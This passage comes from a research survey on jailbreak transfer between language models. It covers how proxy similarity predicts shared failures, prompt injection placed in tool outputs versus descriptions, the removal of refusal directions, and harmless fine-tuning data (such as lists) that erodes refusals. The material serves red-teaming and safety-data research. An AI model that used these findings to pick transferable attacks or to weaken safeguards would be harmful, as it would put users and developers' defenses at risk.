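Two models can place the same texts close together and still refuse different requests. Similarity between their representation spaces therefore helps a safety team only to the extent that it predicts shared failures. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for this link in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

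### Similarity on harmless prompts

Each model replied ten times to each of 10,329 attack prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength on a model is the mean score of the ten replies, and the prompt succeeds if at least one of them scores 0.5 or higher.

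For each pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicts its success on the other, the target. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Angell and colleagues measured similarity between models on 10,000 ordinary instructions, with no harmful text. They computed mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, using 100 neighbors per instruction and vectors taken 80 percent of the way through the network. The score is the number of neighbor links the two models share divided by the number that appear in either model. A score of j means that the models share 2j/(1 + j) of each text's neighbors on average, so a score of 0.5 means they share two thirds.

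No pair with high similarity showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity on harmless text didn't rule out shared weaknesses. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The 380 pairs provide only 190 distinct data points, because the count includes each pair in both directions, while similarity is the same both ways and the researchers averaged the two AUROCs. There are only six larger models, which give 15 points. The researchers also chose the 80 percent depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. Some models, such as Gemma and Gemma 1.1, are closely related, so they may share safety data and other training choices as well as representations.

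Averaging the two directions also hides differences between them, which a symmetric similarity score can't represent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, reports that prompts developed against a well-defended model can easily get past a weaker model's defenses, even when they fail on the model they were written for.

### Training one model to imitate another

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained student models to imitate teachers from other families. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but on none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. To preserve the student's safety training, they also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals.

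After the student, Qwen-2.5 14B, learned from the teacher, Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the share of common neighbors rose from about 44 to 59 percent. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful against the teacher, at every strength threshold tested. The paper plots these gains but doesn't list their values. Attacks developed specifically against the student also transferred better after this training.

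This supports a causal reading because the teacher never changed and the student's training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Shared ancestry or shared safety data might explain why similar models among the original 20 had similar weaknesses, but neither can explain a change that appears during training on harmless answers.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that similarity itself was the cause. The transfer score averages the teacher's failures over the prompts that still work well on the student. If practicing refusals made the student harder to break, weaker attacks would drop out of that average, and the remaining ones might work better on any model. Testing the same prompts on an unrelated third model would help separate the two explanations. The timing also fits imperfectly, since similarity jumped early in training and then leveled off, while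 transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer.

### Repeating pretraining on the same data

The 20 models differ in data, architecture, size and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) held most of these fixed. They started from a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a corpus with particular choices of filtering and mixing. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models.

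They sampled 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse. These rates form the model's vulnerability profile. Sampling noise keeps even identical models from correlating perfectly, so they corrected each correlation r between two profiles:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here the reliabilities ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's profile agrees across two halves of its samples. On the main data recipe, two models from the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930. Correcting for reliabilities of about 0.945 raises this to about 0.984.

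The table compares pairs of models by what they share. A reliable jailbreak is a prompt that the first model fails to refuse at least 90% of the time. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that work best on the first model. It gives the second model's failure rate on those prompts divided by the first model's.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Correlation of template rankings | Reliable jailbreaks also reliable on the second model | Relative failure rate on the first model's top tenth |
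|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.741 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.713 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Using a different pretraining run lowered the correlation between two models' profiles by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest for pairs from the same run, lower for pairs from different runs on the same data, and lowest for pairs that differed in both. The least similar pair from a single run correlated at 0.966, and the most similar pair from different runs at 0.863.

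Repeating a training run with the same seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model two more times from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation apparently give the resulting models different weaknesses. If a developer repeats the target's training exactly to get a proxy, the proxy's failures will therefore be only slightly closer to the target's than those of a model trained on other data.

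Models can also diverge late in pretraining. Chang and colleagues compared two models that started from different late branches of the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, a public model, and received the same kind of safety training. Their profiles correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.93 for two models trained on the safety examples in different orders. An earlier or alternative checkpoint of the target model may therefore be a worse proxy for it than their shared history suggests.

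The differences affect which attack looks most dangerous. Among 91 attack templates (fixed wrappers that can hold any harmful request), the most effective one stayed first in 67 percent of model pairs from the same run but only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data. Some of this change is noise, since each template's score averages only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2 percent of the time on a model from the same run and 25 percent of the time on a model from another run on the same data.

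A profile is distinctive enough to identify the run it came from. Given one profile from each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues matched every remaining model to the right run. With 50 random prompts instead of the full set, they still succeeded 98 percent of the time. But they identified the data recipe for only 24 of 50 models from unfamiliar runs, even with all the prompts.

### What different runs share

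In the last column of the table, however, the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 percent less often on a model from another run of the same recipe, and about 8 percent less often when the recipe also changed. A red team that collected these prompts on a different model from the one it wanted to test would still have a very effective set. On the main data recipe, 4.7 percent of prompts broke every one of the twelve models at least nine times in ten, and 6.7 percent broke each model at most one time in ten.

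For two runs on the same data, only 0.2 percent of prompts reliably jailbroke one model while the other refused at least nine times in ten. From this and the other published shares, I estimate that about one in 200 of a model's reliable jailbreaks would nearly always fail on the other model. Most of the 39 percent that stop being reliable on the other model still work some of the time.

A subset of 1,212 prompts, each placing one of 300 harmful requests in one of the 91 templates, shows what the runs have in common. For every model, Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, then subtracted both effects from the measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails on half of the prompts overall, a template raises the rate by 0.3 and a request lowers it by 0.1. The expected rate for that combination is 0.7, so a measured rate of 0.9 leaves a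 remainder of 0.2.

These remainders correlated at about 0.95 for models from the same run, 0.42 for different runs on the same data, and 0.37 for different recipes. Much of the similarity between runs therefore comes from which templates are strong and which requests are hard to refuse. The combinations of template and request that work vary much more between runs.

Data also affect how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. The recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variation in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the order of the safety examples for 19 percent. These estimates are uncertain, and with a second judge, the run accounted for more of the variation than the recipe.

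Several checks make it unlikely that the main result is an artifact. WildGuard, the judge model, missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowers the average failure rate from 53 to 28 percent. But when two authors labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs. The pattern also appeared with different safety data.

The result is less certain to apply to current systems, because the largest models had only 1 billion parameters. A new run lowered the correlation by 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion. The smaller drop at 1 billion could be the start of a decline with size, but the smaller models failed on most prompts, which reduces the variation in their profiles and makes the comparison unreliable. With another measure of failure, the drop increased with size.

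### Refusal inside models from different runs

Chang and colleagues also examined the activations of twelve models trained on the main data recipe to find the source of the differences. They computed each model's refusal direction and removed it from the model's activations. The models then failed to refuse 94 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, up from 26 percent.

Directions from the same run were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.95. Directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, and removing another run's direction had almost no effect. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a similar result for image classifiers, in which changes to the input image often caused errors in other models but changes to internal representations did not.

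The directions are perpendicular mostly because the runs use different coordinates. After being rotated with a mapping fitted on harmful and harmless instructions, another run's direction had on average 90 percent of the effect of the model's own. It passed the researchers' test for a substantial effect in 11 of 12 models. The size of the effect didn't correlate with how closely the rotated direction matched the model's own, so the two need not be the same direction. Still, the runs seem to refuse in much the same way, even though they refuse different prompts.

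The difference appears in each prompt's refusal score, which is how strongly the prompt activates the refusal direction. When the score was measured at the prompt's last token in a late layer, the model with the higher score tended to refuse the prompt more. Across 72 pairs from different runs, the difference in scores had a correlation of 0.575 with the difference in refusal rates.

To test whether the scores influence refusals, Chang and colleagues changed one model's refusal score on each prompt to match that of a model from another run. They measured how far this moved its profile toward the other model's:

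closure = (new correlation − old correlation) / (correlation within one run − old correlation)

If the correlation between two runs rises from 0.82 to 0.90, and models from one run correlate at 0.984, the gap shrinks by 0.08 out of 0.164, or 49 percent. The average over 12 pairs was also 49 percent. Assigning the same scores to the wrong prompts made the profiles less similar. One number per prompt therefore accounts for about half of the difference in where two runs fail.

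Similar internals were associated with similar failures here, but only for a specific kind of similarity. The same edit two layers earlier and one token back closed just 3 percent of the gap. In the parts of the network where agreement among models from one run was most distinctive, refusal scores had little relation to which prompts broke the models. Chang and colleagues also didn't compare nearest neighbors on harmless text, so their results don't directly test Angell and colleagues' predictor.

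This result changes how to interpret Armstrong and colleagues' successful transfers of refusal directions. If a mapped direction works as well as the target model's own, the two models share a way of refusing, but that alone gives little information about whether the same prompts trigger it in both.

### Families, sizes and kinds of attack

Commercial models differ in more than their pretraining run. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them as agents that use tools, placing identical malicious instructions in either a tool's output or its description. These instructions are prompt injections rather than requests the model should refuse, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety training.

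The models had different weak points. Gemini-3-Flash followed the instructions 9 percent of the time when they were in the output and 75 percent when they were in the description, while GPT-4.1 followed them 55 percent of the time in the output and 7 percent in the description. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that followed the instructions more often changed depending on where the instructions were.

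A model's own record helped predict this weakness. For each model, Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict which attack placement would be riskier on a fourth, and they were right 77 percent of the time. Attacks in the predicted placement succeeded 44.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent when the researchers always put the attack in the tool's output and 46.5 percent when they knew the riskier placement in advance. With only 13 models, the uncertainty is large, and the gain over always using the tool's output could be zero.

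Predictions for a left-out model family were worse. Attacks placed using them succeeded 30.5 percent of the time, compared with about 34.5 percent expected from choosing the place by coin toss. Part of this shortfall may be an artifact, because leaving out a family that leans one way shifts the average of the rest the other way. Even so, data from the other families did not help predict results for the left-out one.

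Sharing a developer doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses either. Munshi and colleagues compared which cells of their grid were filled by attacks on each of five models. For each pair of models, they divided the number of cells filled for both by the number filled for at least one. Pairs among three Anthropic models scored 0.48 to 0.55, while pairs from different developers scored 0.53 to 0.69. These scores partly reflect which cells each search happened to reach. Two searches that each filled 60 percent of the grid at random would score about 0.43.

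Differences in size are also a problem for small proxies. Chang and colleagues compared their models trained on the main data recipe with the public OLMo 2 1B, which had similar safety training. Their models' profiles correlated with OLMo's at 0.32 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.44 for those with 300 million and 0.67 for those with 1 billion. The smallest models failed to refuse 78 percent of the jailbreaks, so their profiles had less variation to match.

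Small models may also appear safe because they can't understand an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that low success rates for encoded prompts may reflect a failure to decode them rather than a refusal, and that this can make an attack's effectiveness depend on model size. For the encoded request about forged prescriptions, a small proxy might give a confused, harmless reply where a larger target gives a harmful answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) considers using small models to screen prompts for a larger one, a defense that works only if the small model fails on the same attacks.

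The scoring rule determines whether a confused reply counts as a failure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in less widely used languages. The attacks succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7 percent of the time when a judge also considered whether the reply was useful. Angell and colleagues scored harmful helpfulness, while Chang and colleagues mainly counted non-refusals, so their results are not directly comparable. However, Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only harmful replies.

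### Shared wrong answers outside safety

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied a related question about ordinary mistakes. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They tried to predict this from the models' replies to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts.

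Their measure starts from file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of reply x, and C(xy) is the size when x and y are compressed together, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two replies that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 650 bytes together have a distance of (650 − 400)/500, or 0.5. Replies with similar patterns compress better together, which lowers the distance. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the bytes of each reply and subtracted the part of the distance predicted from the scrambled versions. The result reflects the order of characters within the replies, beyond the replies' length and which characters they contain.

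Pairs of models that were farther apart shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.216, after controlling for the models' accuracy and the difference in meaning between their replies. This accounts for about 5 percent of the remaining variation in ranks, so the measure is too weak to certify any particular pair. It was somewhat useful for choosing groups of five models that voted on answers. Groups chosen for high diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

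Distances from a general embedding model did worse: with accuracy held fixed, the difference in meaning between two models' replies had almost no correlation with shared wrong answers (−0.019). The relationship was slight with two stronger embedding models. Models can therefore give replies with similar meanings and still make different mistakes, at least on test questions. It is unknown whether the compression measure predicts shared jailbreaks.

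### Dangerous prompts and a particular model's weak points

Angell and colleagues' results can be consistent with Chang and colleagues' because the AUROC can be high even when two models have different exceptions. Suppose half of the attack strategies break each of two models on 95 percent of requests and the other half on 5 percent, and the requests that go against this pattern in one model are unrelated to those in the other. The AUROC would still be about 0.9, because most of the predictable variation lies between strategies. Chang and colleagues' remainders instead measure agreement on the exceptions.

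A rough calculation shows how much a proxy's profile adds. Failure rates on the main data recipe have a standard deviation of about 0.34 across prompts. If one predicts a target's rates from another model's with a straight line, the typical error is

0.34 × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the profiles. Someone who knows only the target's average failure rate would typically be off by 34 percentage points on a given prompt. A model from another data recipe reduces the error to 21 points, and one from another run on the same data reduces it to 20. A model from the target's own pretraining run reduces it to 6. An unrelated proxy is therefore well worth consulting, but matching the target's training data adds very little unless the proxy also comes from the same run.

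Evidence from fine-tuned models is consistent with the idea that sharing a training run matters. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a pretrained model's representations can be used to predict, with about 75 percent accuracy, which jailbreaks will carry over to a fine-tuned version not used to train the predictor.

For some safety purposes, an error of 20 points doesn't matter. If an attacker can try repeatedly, a prompt that works 50 percent of the time is nearly as dangerous as one that works 90 percent of the time. A developer who uses a proxy to collect training prompts should therefore keep prompts that work on the proxy occasionally as well as those that work reliably.

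But the proxy's advantage could shrink as the target improves. Chang and colleagues' models failed often, and the strongest templates worked on nearly all of them. Developers of a well-defended model have probably already trained it against such templates. If its remaining failures come mostly from unusual combinations of template and request, the relevant correlation may be closer to 0.42 than to 0.81. I am extrapolating from small models here, and nobody has tested this on a frontier system.

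A few tests on the target model can provide information that tests on other models don't. In Sakib and colleagues' experiment, trying both placements of the malicious instruction on five pairs of user tasks and instructions achieved 73 percent of the possible improvement over always placing it in the tool's output. But those tests only compared two known placements, and finding an unknown weakness among thousands of possible prompts would take many more.

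## Cases in which the measures disagree

Two measures can rank the same data differently, and the scores alone don't show which ranking to trust. An outcome, such as the accuracy or failure rate of a model trained on the data, can settle this. Not all of the six cases below include an outcome, and without one we can at most explain the disagreement.

### Topics and reasoning in math problems

Jung and colleagues built two sets of math problems to separate what embeddings measure from what gradients measure. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the problems in both sets, working from a few seed problems and a persona at a time. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems but only 100 personas, so it contains many kinds of reasoning and a narrower range of topics. DiversePersona covers more topics but fewer kinds of reasoning, because it used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas.

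The table gives the averages and standard deviations over five runs. G-Vendi is the Vendi score computed on the gradients of a small proxy model, and performance is accuracy on benchmarks outside the training distribution, relative to a reference model.

| Dataset | Examples | Vendi score on embeddings | G-Vendi | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 22.03 ± 0.89 | 63.22 ± 1.05 | 54.77 ± 3.49 |
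| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 24.49 ± 0.45 | 51.94 ± 1.24 | 38.15 ± 8.02 |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 30.79 ± 0.52 | 103.63 ± 1.25 | 63.48 ± 2.59 |
| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 31.16 ± 0.59 | about 88 | 42.14 ± 6.92 |

At 10,000 examples, the embedding measure ranked DiversePersona above DiverseReason, and the gradient measure ranked them the other way around. The model trained on DiverseReason was better by almost 17 points. At 50,000 examples, the embedding scores differed by less than one standard deviation, although the models trained on the two datasets were 21 points apart.

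A problem about a nurse dividing doses and a problem about a baker dividing dough share little vocabulary, so an embedding model places them far apart. If the same steps solve both, their gradients are similar, because the loss is computed only on the solution. A model trained on the nurse's problem then learns little from the baker's.

The gradient-based measure ranked the datasets correctly only when they were the same size. DiversePersona at 50,000 examples has a higher G-Vendi score than DiverseReason at 10,000 (about 88 compared with 63), yet it produced a worse model (42 compared with 55). The evidence also comes from a single pair of datasets, designed to show the contrast. DiversePersona was built from only 100 seed problems, so it may have had other faults, such as many near-copies of the same problem.

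The character in a word problem has no effect on the arithmetic, but Deng and colleagues found that rewriting a harmful request in the manner of a persona can make an attack more likely to succeed. Safety data may therefore need the variety in personas that embeddings overvalued in math.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals, so a company that offers fine-tuning has reason to screen its customers' data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used two measures to rank harmless examples by their similarity to a few known harmful ones. The representation measure compared the model's last-layer vectors at the end of each response. The gradient measure compared the loss gradients for the opening of the response, and it also subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests.

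They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. Before fine-tuning, this older model gave no fully harmful answers to the 520 test requests. The table shows the percentage that got a fully harmful answer afterward. Alpaca and Dolly are general instruction datasets, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| The 100 examples | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 8.2 | 41.0 |
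| Most similar by representation | 71.0 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Least similar by representation | not given | not given | 47.3 |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8 | 17.5 | 19.4 |

On Alpaca, the two measures selected about equally damaging examples. On Dolly, the gradient measure's examples were more damaging. On GSM8K, the representation measure ranked the data backwards, and the examples it placed closest to harmful ones did less damage than random examples.

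The measures also selected different kinds of examples. On Alpaca, the top examples by representation were all lists or bullet points. The gradient selection was more mixed. With one set of harmful reference examples, 45 of the 100 examples it selected asked for a list, and with another set, 32 were math or unit-conversion questions.

Format seems to cause much of the damage. When He and colleagues rewrote the responses in a random Alpaca selection as lists, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. They suggest that training on lists may shift a model's first words from an apology to the number 1. An embedding of the prompts could not reflect this change, because the rewriting changed only the responses.

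Format might also explain the reversal on GSM8K. In Alpaca, lists may lie near harmful answers because many harmful answers give instructions in steps, so the representation measure picks out a format that happens to affect refusals. GSM8K contains only worked solutions to math problems, so similarity to harmful answers must depend on some other feature, which need not affect refusals. He et al. offer the more general explanation that representations don't track how training updates the model.

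These results don't show that gradients are the better space, because He and colleagues also scored the two measures differently, applying the subtraction to gradients but not to representations. Without the subtraction, the top gradient selection led to harmful answers to 46.6 percent of requests on Alpaca and 4.9 percent on Dolly, less than the representation selection on both. The examples with the lowest scores did more damage than those with the highest.

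A component that harmful answers and refusals share could explain why the subtraction matters so much. Suppose the average gradient is c + d for harmful answers and c − d for refusals, where c reflects what the two have in common, such as the requests they respond to. For an example with gradient g, the subtraction gives

g · (c + d) − g · (c − d) = 2 g · d

so c cancels. If one example has g · c = 0.5 and g · d = −0.1, its similarity to harmful answers is 0.4. Another with g · c = 0 and g · d = 0.2 has a similarity of only 0.2. Similarity alone ranks the harmless one higher. After the subtraction, their scores are −0.2 and 0.4, which puts them in the right order.

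He and colleagues also used the Alpaca selections made with Llama-2-7B-Chat to fine-tune three other models, so that Llama-2-7B-Chat served as a proxy.

| Fine-tuned model | Random | By representation | By gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9 | 57.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2 | 49.3 | 48.8 |

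Both selections did more damage than random data on every model, but their lead was smaller on models other than Llama-2-7B-Chat. The representation selection led random data by 58 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 43 on the larger Llama-2 model, 31 on Llama-3 and 15 on Gemma. The gradient selection's lead fell from 54 points to 15. Gradients therefore transferred no better than representations, at least on Alpaca. He and colleagues didn't report selections made with Gemma's own representations or gradients, so it's unclear whether the proxy chose the wrong examples for Gemma or harmless data affect Gemma less.

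### Safety data that resemble later training data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, measured a different similarity, between a model's safety data and the data someone later uses to fine-tune it. For each later dataset, they compared last-token vectors from a chat model without safety training to select the most similar and least similar examples from a set of 7,774 safety examples. They then trained Llama-2 base models on general instructions and the selected safety data, and fine-tuned them on the later dataset.

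The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies after the later fine-tuning. The selections contain 5,000 examples each.

| Later training data | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 7B, full set | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar | 13B, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Alpaca | 74.3 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Harmful examples | 67.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 73.3 |
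| Alpaca | 44.7 | 39.7 | 32.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| Conversation summaries | 39.0 | 35.7 | 29.7 | 80.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model trained on the least similar safety data stayed safer, by up to 10.3 points. Hsiung and colleagues argue that safety training on a narrow distribution breaks down more easily when later training covers the same distribution.

The effect is probably smaller than the largest gap suggests. The 13B models trained on the most similar data were already less safe before the later fine-tuning, averaging 16.7 percent unsafe replies compared with 10.3 percent for those trained on the least similar data. The 7B models started out almost equal, and their later gaps ranged from 5.0 points in favor of the least similar data to 2.7 points against it. The scores differ by multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test prompts.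 With that many prompts, the difference between two rates near 40 percent has a standard error of about 4 points from sampling alone.

The results for the full set are evidence against deleting safety examples that resemble customers' data. The full set contains every example in the least similar selection plus the 2,774 examples closest to the later data. Adding these lowered the unsafe rate in seven of the eight comparisons and raised it by 0.3 points in the other. Similarity seems to matter when a developer can use only a fixed number of examples, and even then the number matters more.

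This is compatible with the argument for a small coverage radius, which concerns the distance from safety data to the harmful requests a model should refuse. Hsiung and colleagues measured the distance from safety data to the data that will change the model's parameters. Safety data could be close to future attacks and far from future training data, and a developer would want both. A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* acknowledges that the similarity scores depend on one choice of representation and could change with the layer or the prompt format.

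### Trick questions and disguised requests

Safety data don't always have to resemble the attacks they protect against. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Beyond Routine Compliance*, 2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions, most of which have nothing to do with safety. One example is whether staying up late makes a person's life longer, since it gives them more waking hours. To answer well, a model has to notice the false premise instead of following the wording.

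They tested three open reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised. Each model had four versions: the original, one trained on trick questions, one on safety data, and one on trick questions and then the same safety data. The safety data consisted of 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 harmless but sensitive ones, with no jailbreaks. The table averages the results for the three models. The first three rows give the percentage of replies that a judge model labeled unsafe or controversial, and the last row gives the percentage of harmless prompts the models refused.

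| Test | Original | Trick questions | Safety data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 80.7 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| Strata-Sword | 44.0 | 40.0 | 30.4 | 19.7 |
| SafeDialBench | 61.3 | 57.3 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 4.3 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, trick questions alone lowered attack success by 9.2 points. Adding them before safety training lowered it by 12.0 points compared with safety training alone. Trick questions helped about three times as much as the safety data on WildJailbreak, but less than the safety data on Strata-Sword.

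Wang and colleagues didn't compute coverage scores, but the trick questions would have scored low on measures of topic. They would add almost nothing to a count of harm categories, and an embedding model would place most of them far from any harmful request. A developer relying on these measures would have left them out.

A small example with invented numbers shows how distant data can help. Each prompt has two coordinates, one for topic and one for the strength of its disguise. A plain harmful request in the safety data is at (5, 0), and a disguised version in the test set is at (5, 3), a distance of 3. A trick question with the same strength of disguise is at (0, 3), which is 5 away from the test request. Adding the trick question to the safety data doesn't change the coverage radius r, because the plain request is still closer. But it could teach the model to react less to disguise, which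 would lower L, the rate at which failures change with distance in the two-model bound.

Wang and colleagues develop a similar idea mathematically. They describe a model's representation of a prompt as Wz + Vn, where z is its meaning and n its surface form, and W and V are matrices. The trick questions come in families, such as false premises and wordplay, and surface form relates to meaning differently in each family. The differences between families span a set of directions, which are the directions of surface variation that the training covers. Disguising a harmful request changes n but not z. If D is the average distance that the disguise moves the representation, then

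D ≤ ρ [ (cos α / κ) √(E/μ) + L′ sin α ]

Here ρ is the typical size of the change in surface form, and α is the angle between that change and the covered directions. E is the model's error in recovering the meaning of trick questions. κ measures how much the families vary along the covered direction in which they vary least, μ is a lower bound on how much meaning varies within a family, and L′ is the model's sensitivity to surface changes outside the covered directions.

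Suppose ρ = 2, κ = μ = 1, √E = 0.1 and L′ = 0.8. If the disguise lies entirely within the covered directions, α is 0 and the bound is 0.2. At 30 degrees the bound is about 0.97, and at 90 degrees it is 1.6. Better performance on trick questions reduces E but not the L′ term, which, like e in the two-model bound, remains however much similar data a developer adds. The theory therefore predicts that trick questions help against disguises that vary in ways the questions also vary, but it guarantees nothing about other disguises.

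The theory is only a possible explanation of the results. It assumes a linear representation, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure the angle or the theory's other quantities. Their analysis of the models' written reasoning also fits the theory imperfectly. If trick questions mainly helped models recognize disguised requests, models trained on them should identify the real request more often. After safety training, models trained with and without trick questions did so at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. But after that step, those trained on trick questions were 14 to 16 points more likely to let a safety rule decide the response before they began to plan a harmful answer.

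The experiment also leaves other explanations open. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and 681 of the trick questions concerned safety. They trained the model on the questions by having it learn from a copy of itself that had seen hints, and they didn't separate the effect of this method from that of the questions. A useful control would apply the same method to 72,000 ordinary questions.

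Adding trick questions to a stronger safety pipeline called SInternal lowered average attack success only from 17.4 to 15.1 percent. All of that improvement came from the DeepSeek model, while the average for the two Qwen3 models rose by 0.4 percentage points. Trick questions may therefore add little once safety training is good enough, though the Qwen3 models had less room to improve.

### A taxonomy and two encoders

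When researchers collect attacks to use as training data, they need to know how many different kinds they have. *AutoPI* (2026) counts how many of the 34 techniques in a published taxonomy appear among successful prompt injections. The paper warns that this measure is circular for its own system, which writes attacks from the same taxonomy. A high count could reflect how the system produced the attacks and how the researchers labeled them, rather than real variety.

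They took two precautions against this. They gave the language model that labeled the attacks only the text, not the technique each attack was meant to use. They also replaced the attacker's goal with placeholders, so that differences in goals wouldn't affect the comparison, and then compared the attacks using two embedding models. F2LLM-v2-14B was instructed to represent a text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B was given no instruction.

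The table compares samples of 98 successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B from each system. AutoPI appears twice, once sweeping through the taxonomy and once repeatedly rewriting a single template. The other three are rival systems.

| System | Techniques found | Vendi score, strategy encoder | Vendi score, general encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 22.9 | 9.7 | 10.6–11.8 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
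| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 3.4 | lowest of these five |
| CtH | 16.5 | 5.9 | 10.6–11.8 |
| AutoPI, one template | 14.9 | 8.0 | 10.6–11.8 |

AutoPI's full sweep ranks first under the taxonomy. With the strategy encoder, it has the same Vendi score as PIMiner and a slightly higher mean distance (0.47 compared with 0.45), but with the general encoder, PIMiner is clearly ahead. CtH is far behind the full sweep with the strategy encoder but about level with it with the general encoder.

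Differences in topic or wording could explain why CtH's attacks score as more varied under the general encoder, since the placeholders removed only the goals. *AutoPI* notes that surface edits can inflate embedding distances. Such edits would not change an attack's category in the taxonomy if they left its technique unchanged.

But the taxonomy and the strategy encoder also disagree with each other. AutoDojo's attacks include more techniques than CtH's but have a lower Vendi score. This can happen when most attacks combine the same few techniques and other techniques appear only occasionally. A count gives each rare technique full weight, whereas the Vendi score gives it little. This difference would remain even if the encoder recognized every technique perfectly.

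Repetition affects AutoPI's scores too. AutoPI begins with a fixed template and stops at the first success, so about a quarter of the full sweep's successes are the same text apart from the goal. When the researchers left out the scenarios in which this template worked, both encoders ranked the full sweep above PIMiner, and the strategy encoder gave Vendi scores of 14.9 for the full sweep and 10.1 for PIMiner. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts easy successes as part of a system's output or excludes them to see what else it can find.

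The choice of encoder also mattered on a second benchmark, although each sample there contained only eight successes. Compared with the full sweep and PIMiner, CtH had the lowest mean distance under the strategy encoder and the highest under the general encoder.

These results don't establish which measure is best for choosing training data, because the experiment doesn't include models trained on the different collections. The strategy encoder is also not a fully independent check. The taxonomy's creators used it in their own work, so it might reflect their judgment of which differences matter. A fairer test would be to train a separate copy of the same model on an equal number of attacks from each collection, then attack every copy with techniques missing from all the collections.

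### The same behavior with different margins

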